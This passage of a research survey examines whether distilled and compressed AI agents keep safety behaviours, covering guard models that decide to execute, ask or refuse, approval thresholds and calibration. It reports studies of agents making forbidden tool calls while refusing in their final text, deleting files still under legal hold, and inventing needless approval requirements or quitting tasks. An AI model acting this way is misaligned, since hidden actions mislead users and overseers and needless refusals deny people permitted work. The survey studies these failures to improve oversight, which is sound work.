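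Of the other two models, Qwen3-8B added only 0.2 steps per answer, and its perplexity had risen by 17%, just over the limit. Llama 3.1 8B added 1.3 steps, but only after its perplexity had risen by 29%, which a developer would notice. The pruned models did much better than the factorized ones in all three families, but only Mistral clearly failed this test while passing the perplexity check. Quantized models passed at moderate strength and failed slightly at higher strength.

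The models also listed the steps without carrying them out. Some of the added steps may have come from the other procedure on the page. An agent that confuses two procedures could still do something nobody asked for, and it might have no reason to check, because it would treat the step as part of the instructions.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A student model may keep its teacher's refusals in chat but still take the harmful action when it has a tool to do so. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for cases where an agent made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. They tested six large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on improper requests in fields such as medicine, finance and law.

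All six models did this sometimes. When the system prompt told them to check whether each action was authorized, it happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs. Among runs that ended in a refusal, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, the rate reached 79% for GPT-5.2.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The researchers generally counted any call to a tool that could return sensitive data as forbidden, and they scored only the text after the last call. An agent that opened a patient's records, read them and then declined to share them would count as one of these cases. But it would still have opened the records, and a user who read only the refusal wouldn't know.

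In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on open models, including three with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model matched requests, one in plain chat and others with tools available.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
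| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen3 14B and Llama had almost the same refusal rate in chat, so a chat test wouldn't have distinguished them, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make the unsafe call. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls isn't very reassuring, because it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

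The wording of the requests may explain part of the gap, because the tool versions specified which tool to use and the chat versions didn't. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along the refusal direction inside the five models. In four of them, it was weaker when tools were available than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from making any call. Strengthening refusal in this way would probably make an agent less useful without teaching it to choose safer actions.

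Long runs may weaken refusal further. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that failures to refuse became more common in models that handle images and text as the number of tool calls grew. Repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced these failures by 7.6% on average, which suggests that the tool results had partly obscured the request.

None of these experiments compares a distilled student with its teacher, so they can't show whether distillation widens the gap between what a model says and what it does. They show that a good refusal score in chat, including the scores in the section on refusal after distillation, isn't enough to call an agent safe. Models also tend to ask for approval less often when acting than when judging someone else's action, as described in the section on how to measure whether a safety behavior was kept.

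## Training a small model to decide when a person should approve

Suppose a business owner tells an agent to pay an invoice. If the invoice doesn't give an amount, the agent should ask for it. If the amount is clear but unusually large, the agent should ask for approval. If the payment is meant to hide money from an auditor, the agent should refuse, whatever the owner says. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, gives each of these responses its own label. A model can learn one without the others, so a model that reliably notices an empty field may still send an irreversible payment without asking for approval when every field is filled in.

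A developer can train the agent to ask a person a question instead of making a tool call, or add a separate guard model that reviews each action the agent proposes and can hold it until a person approves. The first approach needs no second model, but distillation and compression can damage the agent's ability to ask. A guard model can stay the same when the developer replaces or shrinks the agent, but it delays every step and can only react to what the agent proposes.

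### A guard that can execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model to decide whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. Their data set has 9,203 proposed actions. About half (4,575) came from an agent working in real software, including a ticketing system, a password manager and a medical records system. The researchers hosted this software and filled it with invented data. The other actions came from five existing benchmarks.

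Two language models, which the paper doesn't name, independently labeled each action using a list of 14 patterns. For example, the list assigns "execute" to reading a file, "ask" to an ambiguous target or an approval the agent received second-hand, and "refuse" to wiping an audit trail. The researchers settled disagreements between the two models and checked every label in the test set, where they report 92% human agreement.

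The "ask" label covers both missing information and missing permission. The largest of the five benchmarks, *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), contains 2,147 of the actions and tests only whether a model notices that it lacks information or a suitable tool. A good score on asking therefore partly reflects how well a model spots missing information.

The guard reads the user's task, any stored notes about the user's preferences, the agent's earlier actions with their results, and the proposed action. It writes its reasoning, then one of three special decision tokens, then a short explanation, with a question for the user if it chose to ask. Chen and colleagues trained the guard from Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on 7,767 of the actions and kept 1,436 for testing.

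#### The threshold

A developer can make the finished guard more or less cautious without retraining it. Let $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities it gives to the tokens for execute, ask and refuse. If $p_R$ is at least as large as each of the others, the guard refuses. Otherwise it computes

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and executes the action if $q_E$ is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$. If $q_E$ is lower, it asks.

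Suppose the guard assigns 60% to execute, 30% to ask and 10% to refuse. Then $q_E$ is 0.67, so with the paper's main threshold of 0.68 the guard asks, even though execute has twice the probability of ask. Raising the threshold $\tau$ produces more questions and fewer unapproved actions, and it never changes a refusal.

Because $q_E$ leaves out $p_R$, the rule ignores the probability of refusal unless refusal is the top choice. If the guard gives 50% to execute, 45% to refuse and 5% to ask, $q_E$ is 0.91 and the action goes ahead. A developer could fix this by having the guard also ask whenever $p_R$ exceeds some modest level.

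#### Results

In the table, over-asking is the share of actions labeled "execute" that the guard classified as "ask", and under-asking is the share labeled "ask" that it classified as "execute".

| Model | Accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| Safety Sentry (the same model after training) | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
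| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |

Training reduced both over-asking and under-asking, so the model didn't just become more cautious. Increasing model size without this training helped much less. The untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached 55.5% accuracy and still under-asked 48% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also kept an email server called Mailu out of training. On 198 actions there, the guard was 85% accurate and refused 93.5% of harmful actions. Its main weakness in this unfamiliar software was asking needless questions, with an over-asking rate of 16.5% and an under-asking rate of 7.7%.

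#### Learning one user's preferences

Whether an action needs approval can depend on whose agent it is. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes to create a public link to a document, with no password or expiry date. The guard correctly flagged the action for approval when one user's notes required both for that file, and correctly let it proceed when another user's notes allowed a link without a password.

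To find out where this ability came from, the researchers retrained the guard without the 1,535 examples that included such notes. Accuracy on test cases with notes fell from 87.5% to 74.3%. Over-asking on those cases rose from 10.5% to 29.0%, and under-asking rose from 4.5% to 16.6%. Having a fifth less training data probably isn't the main cause, because accuracy on cases without notes fell by less than 2 points. The retrained guard could still read the notes but hadn't learned how they should change its decision.

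The notes in the main test are unusually clear, naming the exact files and tools they cover. When the researchers gave the guard contradictory or outdated notes for 100 cases, under-asking was 12.0%, compared with 5.7% for the original notes.

### How far to trust the result

The comparison with Claude and GPT favors Safety Sentry, which trained on thousands of examples labeled by the same rules as the test, while the other models had only a short written prompt. Some of those rules are conventions that a sensible reviewer might not guess. For example, the labeling models had to refuse any ongoing forwarding of internal mail to an outside address, whatever the stated purpose. Asking a person would also be reasonable, and Safety Sentry itself did so in one such case. The untrained Qwen model was at the same disadvantage, so part of the rise from 52% to 91% comes from learning these rules.

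The researchers picked the threshold of 0.68 because it gave the lowest total of over-asking and under-asking on the test set. Picking a threshold this way tends to make results look better than they are, so they also picked one using separate development data. That threshold was 0.65 and gave 4.6% over-asking and 5.1% under-asking on the test set, so the choice of data made little difference.

The guard under-asked more often in other runs in the same paper. When the researchers retrained it to compare two ways of training the decision tokens, it under-asked about 16% of the time in both versions. When they tested it with the agent setup that had produced the training data, it under-asked 14.7% of the time and over-asked 4.8%. A different threshold can't explain the second result, because over-asking would have fallen as under-asking rose, and it was almost the same as in the main result.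 An under-asking rate between 5% and 16% is a fairer summary than 5%, though even 16% is far better than the 47% before training.

The evidence from the email server is weak. Safety Sentry beat Claude Opus 4.7 there by 85% to 81%, a difference of nine actions. Also, the reported over-asking rates for the two models can't be fractions of the same number of actions, so the researchers may not have scored both against identical labels. The 7.7% under-asking rate appears to be 3 misses out of 39, too few cases to estimate the true rate precisely.

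The test set also has a higher share of actions that need approval (34%) than most agents would encounter. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which need approval, and the guard misses 5% of those 20 and asks needlessly about 5% of the rest. On average, it would request approval for 19 of the 20 actions that need it and for 49 that don't. More than two thirds of its requests would be needless, even though its over-asking rate is only 5%.

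#### The labels as distillation

Training on labels that other language models wrote is a form of distillation. Safety Sentry trained its guard on written reasoning as well as on the decision. The researchers reviewed only the cases where the two labeling models disagreed, so the guard was trained on any mistake that both made. Lukasik and colleagues found that image classifiers inherit their teachers' errors in this way. The results compare the guard with untrained models but not with the models that labeled its data, so they don't show how much of the teachers' judgment it retained.

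A threshold can't fix mistakes that the guard is confident about. In one test case, a colleague said that the data protection officer had approved making him an administrator. The guard should have asked, because the approval was second-hand. Instead, it assigned 89% probability to executing and 7% to asking, which makes $q_E$ about 0.92. A threshold high enough to catch this mistake would also interrupt many routine actions.

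Among three of the services, the threshold with the lowest total error was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for the ticketing system. Chen and colleagues interpret this as riskier settings needing more caution. But their criterion counts a needless question and an unapproved action as equally bad in every service, so it takes no account of risk. (The next section derives a threshold from the cost of each error.)

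### Teaching the agent itself to ask

Ross and colleagues trained the agent to recognize when it shouldn't call a tool. For each question in their test, the agent can call a tool, ask for a missing detail, admit that the available tools can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because the questions depend on live or private data.

The two trained models have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia made their base versions by pruning and distillation. A larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, generated the training examples. The baseline in the table is the same base model trained on ordinary tool-use data. Fine-tuning added examples of the right response, while preference training came after the baseline training and used pairs of a right and a wrong response.

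| Model | Right type of response | Tool calls when no tool existed | Correct calls when a tool was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| 4B, preference training | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| 8B baseline | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, preference training | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Models that had been pruned and distilled could therefore still learn this behavior from a few thousand examples. But fine-tuning made both models too reluctant to call tools they needed. Preference training avoided this problem in the 8-billion-parameter model and reduced it in the smaller one. Trajectory distillation resembles this fine-tuning, so it may have the same side effect.

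The same model wrote the training and test questions, so the trained models might have learned only its phrasing. The researchers checked this by having the models write free answers, which GPT-4 Turbo sorted into the four types. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain from preference training was larger by this measure.

Labels can encourage over-asking too if annotators choose "ask" whenever they are unsure. The labeling guide in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forbids using a request for information as a cautious fallback.

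Asking more often doesn't necessarily help an agent complete its task. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents of 2 and 4 billion parameters on booking tasks in which some of the user's sentences never reached the agent. Warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after information was lost, but success rose by only 1.9 points in an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points in a trained one. The agents were bad at recognizing what they lacked, and flagged as missing about half of the details they had already received. When the researchers replayed conversations from the point where something was lost, a single well-timed question helped far more than asking after every loss.

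### Changing the instructions

Without any training, a developer can also change how often an agent asks for approval. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied agents that summarize their history when they run out of room for it, then continue from the summary. The summaries sometimes contained made-up approval requirements. Chu traced many of these to the agent's earlier guesses that an ordinary action might need approval, and suspected that a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," had led to those guesses. Chu replaced it with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it."

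Chu compared the two sentences using Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, in 1,920 runs with each prompt.

| | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a needless request for approval | 278 (14.5%) | 112 (5.8%) |
| Runs with a request for a required approval | 1,030 (53.6%) | 1,015 (52.9%) |

The new sentence removed most of the needless approval requests and almost none of the needed ones. On a second set of tasks, with 3,840 runs per prompt, the number of requests for required approvals again hardly changed (2,205 and 2,199). Unauthorized actions rose from 244 to 260. The change was not significant, but Chu didn't design the trials to rule out a small increase in harm.

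This fix suits only some settings. In Chu's tasks, the rules or the user's request always named every action that needed approval. An agent should ask before deleting someone's only copy of a photo even if no rule requires it, and the new sentence might discourage that. Chu didn't test unwritten requirements. The prompts also ran on different hardware in the second set of trials, though not in the first.

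The summaries can also err in the other direction, by listing an approval as valid when someone had withdrawn it or nobody with authority had given it. Chu took 30 such cases, ran each four times, and found that replacing the false statement with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7. Chu chose this pooled comparison after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11. A long-running agent therefore has to keep an accurate record of the answers it receives, in addition to asking the right questions.

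#### Telling an agent to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. Quitting is cruder than asking because it ends the task, though the agent gives an explanation. They tested 12 models on the same ToolEmu tasks that Plaut used. On average, the instruction raised safety by 0.40 on the 3-point scale and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

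The averages hide a large difference between the two small open models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety: before, after | Helpfulness: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 0.88, 1.30 | 1.05, 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

The instruction had no useful effect on Llama, so a developer can't assume a prompt that works on a large model will work on a small one.

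Even Qwen's improvement may not reflect good judgment about when to quit. If it had quit a random third of the tasks before doing anything, and each of these had scored 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, its averages would have been about 1.6 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness. Qwen actually scored lower on safety and higher on helpfulness, perhaps because it quit some tasks only after taking a risky step. Small differences in these scores may not mean much, because a language model assigned them.

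### Shrinking a safety classifier

No study in this literature distills a large, well-tested approval guard into a smaller one and compares the two. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers that label text as safe or harmful. Labeling text is a narrower skill than deciding when to ask for approval and depends less on context, so it should be easier to preserve through distillation.

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, combined pruning, 4-bit quantization and distillation to fit such a classifier into 440 megabytes for use on phones. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Distillation improved the small model's F1 score by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. (F1 combines the share of harmful text that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

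| Language | F1: 8B teacher, ordinary 1B model, compressed model | False alarms: 8B teacher, ordinary 1B model, compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939, 0.899, 0.904 | 4.0%, 9.0%, 8.4% |
| French | 0.943, 0.939, 0.873 | 3.6%, 1.2%, 7.2% |
| German | 0.877, 0.851, 0.847 | 3.2%, 6.0%, 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.860, 0.798, 0.844 | 6.0%, 10.8%, 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.871, 0.815, 0.782 | 5.0%, 8.8%, 10.4% |

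In English, the compressed model did slightly better than the ordinary 1-billion-parameter version but raised twice as many false alarms as its teacher. Results in other languages were uneven, which testing only in English would not have shown. Compared with the ordinary version, false alarms rose sixfold in French and more than doubled in German, while F1 improved in Portuguese.

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled the same teacher into a 435-million-parameter student. The student's F1 averaged 0.727 over four tests, compared with 0.708 for the teacher, and rose to 0.736 when the researchers added more varied harmful examples. On OpenAI's moderation test, however, the student scored 0.724 and the teacher 0.806. The student also trained on true labels from a data set that supplied one of the four tests, so its higher average doesn't show that distillation alone improved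 on the teacher. A smaller student, with 71 million parameters and the same added data, averaged only 0.644.

Lee and colleagues got the best results when the student learned from the teacher's yes-or-no verdicts rather than its probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues found that language models trained on a teacher's top choices became overconfident. A guard trained on verdicts might therefore classify well but produce probabilities unsuitable for setting a threshold.

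Rare kinds of harm need deliberate protection. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) also used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the teacher, and scored the students on labels made without it. A half-billion-parameter student, one-sixteenth the teacher's size, performed almost as well overall. It caught 70.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for the teacher, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless ones, compared with 4.8%.

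But this depended on how the training treated rare categories. Self-harm was the rarest, with about 1,300 of roughly 97,000 examples. The researchers increased the weight of examples in each category by

$$w = \min\left(12,\ \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{category}}}}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{category}}$ is the number of examples in the category and $n_{\text{other}}$ is the number outside it. For self-harm this gives a weight of about 9. When they removed the weights from a 4-million-parameter student, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of all harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the student called nearly everything safe. This comes from one training run of a very small model, but the drop is large and matches the earlier argument about averaged loss. If only a few of a student's training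 examples call for approval, giving them extra weight is a cheap precaution.

A guard also needs well-calibrated probabilities if a developer plans to adjust it with a threshold, and accuracy scores don't measure calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agent trajectories that is trained with a calibration step. Removing that step barely changed F1 but raised expected calibration error by 18 to 28 points on three tests. Existing guards are often poorly calibrated at every size. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the average calibration error of Qwen3Guard was 16.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 13.8 at 8 billion. For ShieldGemma it was 19.8 at 2 billion, 11.9 at 9 billion and 16.1 at 27 billion. A threshold chosen for a large guard may therefore trigger approval requests at a very different rate in a small one, even if the two are equally accurate.

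## How lost calibration and missed rare cases change asking

An agent can decide when to ask by comparing its confidence with a threshold, and the best threshold depends on two costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is fine, meaning that the person would have approved it. If a wrong action costs $c_w$ and a question costs $c_a$, acting without asking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. The agent should therefore ask when

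$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_a, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_w}$$

If a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and a question carries a loss of 5, the agent should act only when it is at least 95% sure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimizes expected loss when the agent's confidence is calibrated.

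The threshold should differ between actions. If the agent moves files to a trash folder and the owner can restore them, the penalty for a wrong move might be only 10, and the threshold falls to 50%. By the same rule, Safety Sentry's threshold of 0.68 would suit settings where a wrong action is about three times as bad as a question, provided the guard's probabilities were calibrated.

The rule also assumes that the person spots every bad action. Suppose they approve half of the bad actions without noticing. For an action with a 90% chance of being fine, asking then means a loss of 5 from the question plus 5 in expected damage. That total of 10 is no better than the expected damage from acting without asking. Asking too often also makes the person more likely to miss bad actions.

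### Four bad actions in a thousand

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 40 of which have a true 90% chance of being fine. A calibrated teacher reports 90% on those 40 and asks about all of them, at a cost of 200. Its student reports 97%, which is above the 95% threshold, so the student takes all 40 actions without asking. About four of them are wrong, for an expected cost of 400. If the two models do equally well on the other 960 actions, the student's overall accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points lower.

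Expected calibration error would hardly show the problem either. The student's confidence is off by 7 points on 4% of its actions, which adds only 0.28 points to the average.

An error in confidence changes the decision only if it moves the reported confidence across the threshold. A student that reported 94%, or even 60%, on the 40 risky actions would still ask about them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, so a student that is overconfident by 7 points everywhere acts whenever the true chance is above 88%. Underconfidence does less harm in this example, because a needless question loses at most 5, while failing to ask can lose up to 95 more than asking would.

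A student could become this overconfident through ordinary training on teacher-written answers. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) describes training ten small students on single answers sampled from a GPT-2 teacher. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's because each student saw only one of the teacher's possible answers to each question. These models are old and very small, though.

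### When a new threshold is enough

A developer can fix when the student asks by changing the threshold only if the student's confidence still ranks the actions correctly. Suppose the other 960 actions each have a 99% chance of being fine, and the student reports 99% confidence on them. Its 97% confidence on the risky actions is too high but still below 99%, so raising the threshold to 98% makes it ask about those 40 and no others.

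Suppose a different student reports 98.6% confidence on every action, which matches its overall accuracy. It is well calibrated but has no discrimination, so any threshold makes it ask about every action or none.

| Model and threshold | Questions | Expected bad actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 95% | 40 | 9.6 | 1,160 |
| Student with shifted confidence, 95% | 0 | 13.6 | 1,360 |
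| Same student, 98% | 40 | 9.6 | 1,160 |
| Student without discrimination, 95% | 0 | 13.6 | 1,360 |
| Same student, 99% | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

A partial loss of discrimination can be almost as bad. Suppose a student gives low confidence to half of the risky actions and, by mistake, to a tenth of the routine ones. If it asks about all of these, it asks 116 questions and the total cost is 1,644, which is higher than if it never asked. Only about 2.6% of the actions it asks about would have been wrong, and asking lowers the total cost only when that share is above 5%. This student's total cost is lowest if it stops asking, so its developer has to improve its discrimination before more questions can help.

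*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows the same difference between calibration and discrimination in real agent runs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 300 questions by searching for information, and at each step estimated its chance of getting the final answer right. Recalibrating these estimates with labeled runs cut their calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, and as few as 25 labeled runs usually helped. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, stayed at 0.59. The correction worked mainly on average. At the worst-calibrated step position, the error fell only from 0.289 to 0.260, so a threshold that is right for a whole run may be wrong late in it.

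### How eight models traded mistakes against questions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds models use when nobody tells them the costs. They tested two models from each of four families on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film preferences, plus a side test on moral dilemmas. Each scenario stated how accurate a simple rule was in such cases, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. The table shows the stated accuracy at which each model handed over half of its decisions, according to a straight-line fit.

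| Family | Models | Accuracy at which half of decisions go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 397B | 56%, 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini | 91%, 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick, 3.3 70B | 92%, over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B, Small 24B | over 100%, 85% |

A value over 100% means the fitted line stays above half even at perfect accuracy. The right threshold depends on the consequences of asking or not asking, so none of these is wrong in itself. But the smaller Qwen model asked much less readily than the larger one, while the smaller GPT-5 model asked much more readily. A developer who replaces a large model with a small one from the same family can't assume it will ask at the same point. These pairs aren't known to be teachers and students, so the comparison isn't evidence about distillation itself.

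The researchers also removed the accuracy statements and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it handed over decisions. These indirect estimates exceeded the true accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident in nearly all conditions, by up to 41 points. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred belief of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. But no single new threshold would fix its errors, because it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

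#### What training carried over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as handing over, so the right threshold for acting is 75% confidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating this ratio barely changed the share of correct decisions (from 62.0% to 63.9%), and letting it reason at length without the ratio made little difference either (61.9%). Doing both raised the share to 78.8%.

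Fine-tuning worked far better. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on written reasoning with three steps: taking the accuracy from the statement, calculating the expected cost of acting, and comparing it with the cost of handing over. The model then made the right choice 98–100% of the time, including on film preferences, which the training had left out. The tests used the same six cost ratios as the training, so the film-preference result is the strongest evidence that the skill transfers.

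When the researchers removed the accuracy statement on two of the tasks, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and to 48–68% when a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as handing over. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it how to use a probability but not how to judge its own accuracy. An agent choosing its next action rarely receives a reliable accuracy estimate, so in use it would have to make that judgment itself.

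### Situations the teacher never met

An agent's mistakes affect what it sees next, which gives confidence another way to go wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls the result the calibration-transfer gap. Suppose $\hat R$ is an estimate of an agent's chance of finishing its task, and that it is perfectly calibrated on the teacher's runs. The gap is its largest error on runs by the student:

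$$\Delta = \sup_c \,\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{student}}(\text{success} \mid \hat R = c) - c\,\bigr|$$

If the student succeeds in only 70% of the cases where the estimate is 90%, the gap is at least 20 points.

The survey gives two reasons to expect such a gap. Small imitation errors lead the student into situations the teacher never met, where the estimate may be wrong. The student is also less able to recover from situations the teacher would have handled, so the estimate is too optimistic. If a student has a 2% chance at each step of straying from what the teacher's runs covered, and never gets back, it will have strayed in about a third of its runs by step 20. Busbridge and colleagues' well-calibrated students avoided this problem because they were tested on ordinary web text, which doesn't change when the model makes a mistake.

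On-policy distillation should help, since the teacher scores the student's own runs. Luo and colleagues give the example of a student that leaves out a required input, gets an error message and then learns the corrected call from the teacher. But one method they describe gives the teacher's feedback less weight when the divergence between the two models grows from one step to the next, so a student may get the least guidance when its behavior is moving away from the teacher's. Nobody has tested whether on-policy distillation narrows the calibration gap, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

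The survey's researchers searched separately for papers on distillation and uncertainty in agents to check how little work exists. They found 21 papers posted by July 9, 2026, and read the seven most relevant in full. One distilled calibrated beliefs about an opponent into an 8-billion-parameter student and scored those beliefs turn by turn. None tested whether a student's confidence in finishing a task was accurate on its own runs.

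Zhang and colleagues' method for repairing overconfidence would suit the cost rule, because it trains a model to output its own success rate instead of its teacher's. But it needs several graded attempts at each task, which is impractical outside a simulation if an attempt sends an email or deletes a file.

### Studies that tested both teacher and student

No published study seems to report how often a teacher and its distilled student each ask for approval when an action needs it. The claim that lost calibration leads a student to miss questions it should ask is therefore an inference, supported by the cost rule and by experiments on related behaviors.

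Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, measured a different kind of asking. Their teacher is a program that tracks how likely each possible answer is and picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. The student is Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task and measure | Student before training | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuits: solved completely | 0% | 93% | 100% |
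| Film recommendation: rank of the chosen film (0 is best) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Word guessing: attempts needed | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to ask good questions. On tasks where the final decision required more than reading off the answers, students that copied only the teacher's questions gathered plenty of information but used it badly. Students that also learned to write out the teacher's beliefs did substantially better. The skill didn't transfer to a task left out of training. The student also never had to choose between asking and taking a risky action, so these results provide little evidence about whether it can judge when to ask.

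*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that handle requests from a larger cloud agent. For each item, the model can act, skip it or ask the user. In one task, the model should delete old files unless they are under a legal hold. After correctly deleting a file whose hold had been lifted, it becomes more likely to delete a file whose hold is still active. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of runs without a violation fell from 99.0% to 69.8% after one such correct deletion.

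Checking a model's confidence alone might not catch this mistake. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, several models mostly wrote that the forbidden action was allowed. Repeating the request increased the risk. When given the same request ten times in separate sessions, Qwen3.5-4B carried it out at least once in 45% of cases, compared with 7% without the earlier deletion.

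The researchers then distilled the decisions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rarely made this mistake, into eleven other models. Every training example came from a queue that paired a restricted item with a similar one whose restriction someone had lifted. For three of the students, they also tried leaving out the cases where the restriction had been lifted and using a teacher that often made the mistake. The table shows the share of runs without a violation after a correct deletion or similar action.

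| Student | Before distillation | Full training | Without lifted cases | Flawed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.8% | 100% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

Leaving one unusual kind of case out of the training data made Granite much less safe than it was before distillation, even though its teacher handled such cases well. This is direct evidence that gaps in the training data can harm a model's decision about whether to act. The flawed teacher's students learned only from its actions, without its other text, but students trained the same way on the good teacher made no mistakes.

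Tian and colleagues count both skipping and asking as safe, so a student that silently skipped an item when it should have asked would still get a full score. They did check for over-asking, and found that the students asked about ordinary items no more often than before, within a preset margin, and still acted on the items whose restrictions had been lifted.

Two studies of abstention, or declining to answer a question, also bear on the inference. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compares distillation with ordinary fine-tuning in small models. In every training run of Gemma 2 2B, distillation lost more of the reference model's abstentions than fine-tuning did, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Where the reference model rarely abstained, distillation preserved its abstentions about as well as running that model again. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning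 models declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. But when told to protect private data in a privacy test, they leaked it in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for ordinary assistants. Distillation may therefore make a model less careful in one setting and more careful in another.

### The case for training asking directly

A poorly calibrated model may still ask well, because asking is a narrow skill that developers can train directly. Safety Sentry cut both under-asking and over-asking with fewer than 8,000 examples, and Tian and colleagues needed only 2,808. A model can also learn to ask before every permanent deletion, however confident it is, so poor calibration wouldn't affect that rule. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, models' estimates of their own accuracy were largely unrelated to the thresholds at which they handed over decisions.

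A developer can also do this training last, so that distillation and compression can't damage it. Five of the students that Tian and colleagues trained were already 4-bit models, with 30 to 36 billion parameters, and training them with LoRA removed nearly all of the effect.

Direct training works best for cases that someone thought to include. Tian and colleagues tested ten of their student models on approving timesheets and dispatching repair work, which the training had left out, and the benefit carried over in eight. In Nemotron-Cascade-2, distillation had removed the whole effect on the trained tasks but only about 9% of it on the new ones. In Jais-3-7B, the effect on the new tasks was too small to show whether the training had helped. The new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones, so real work could differ much more from the training examples.

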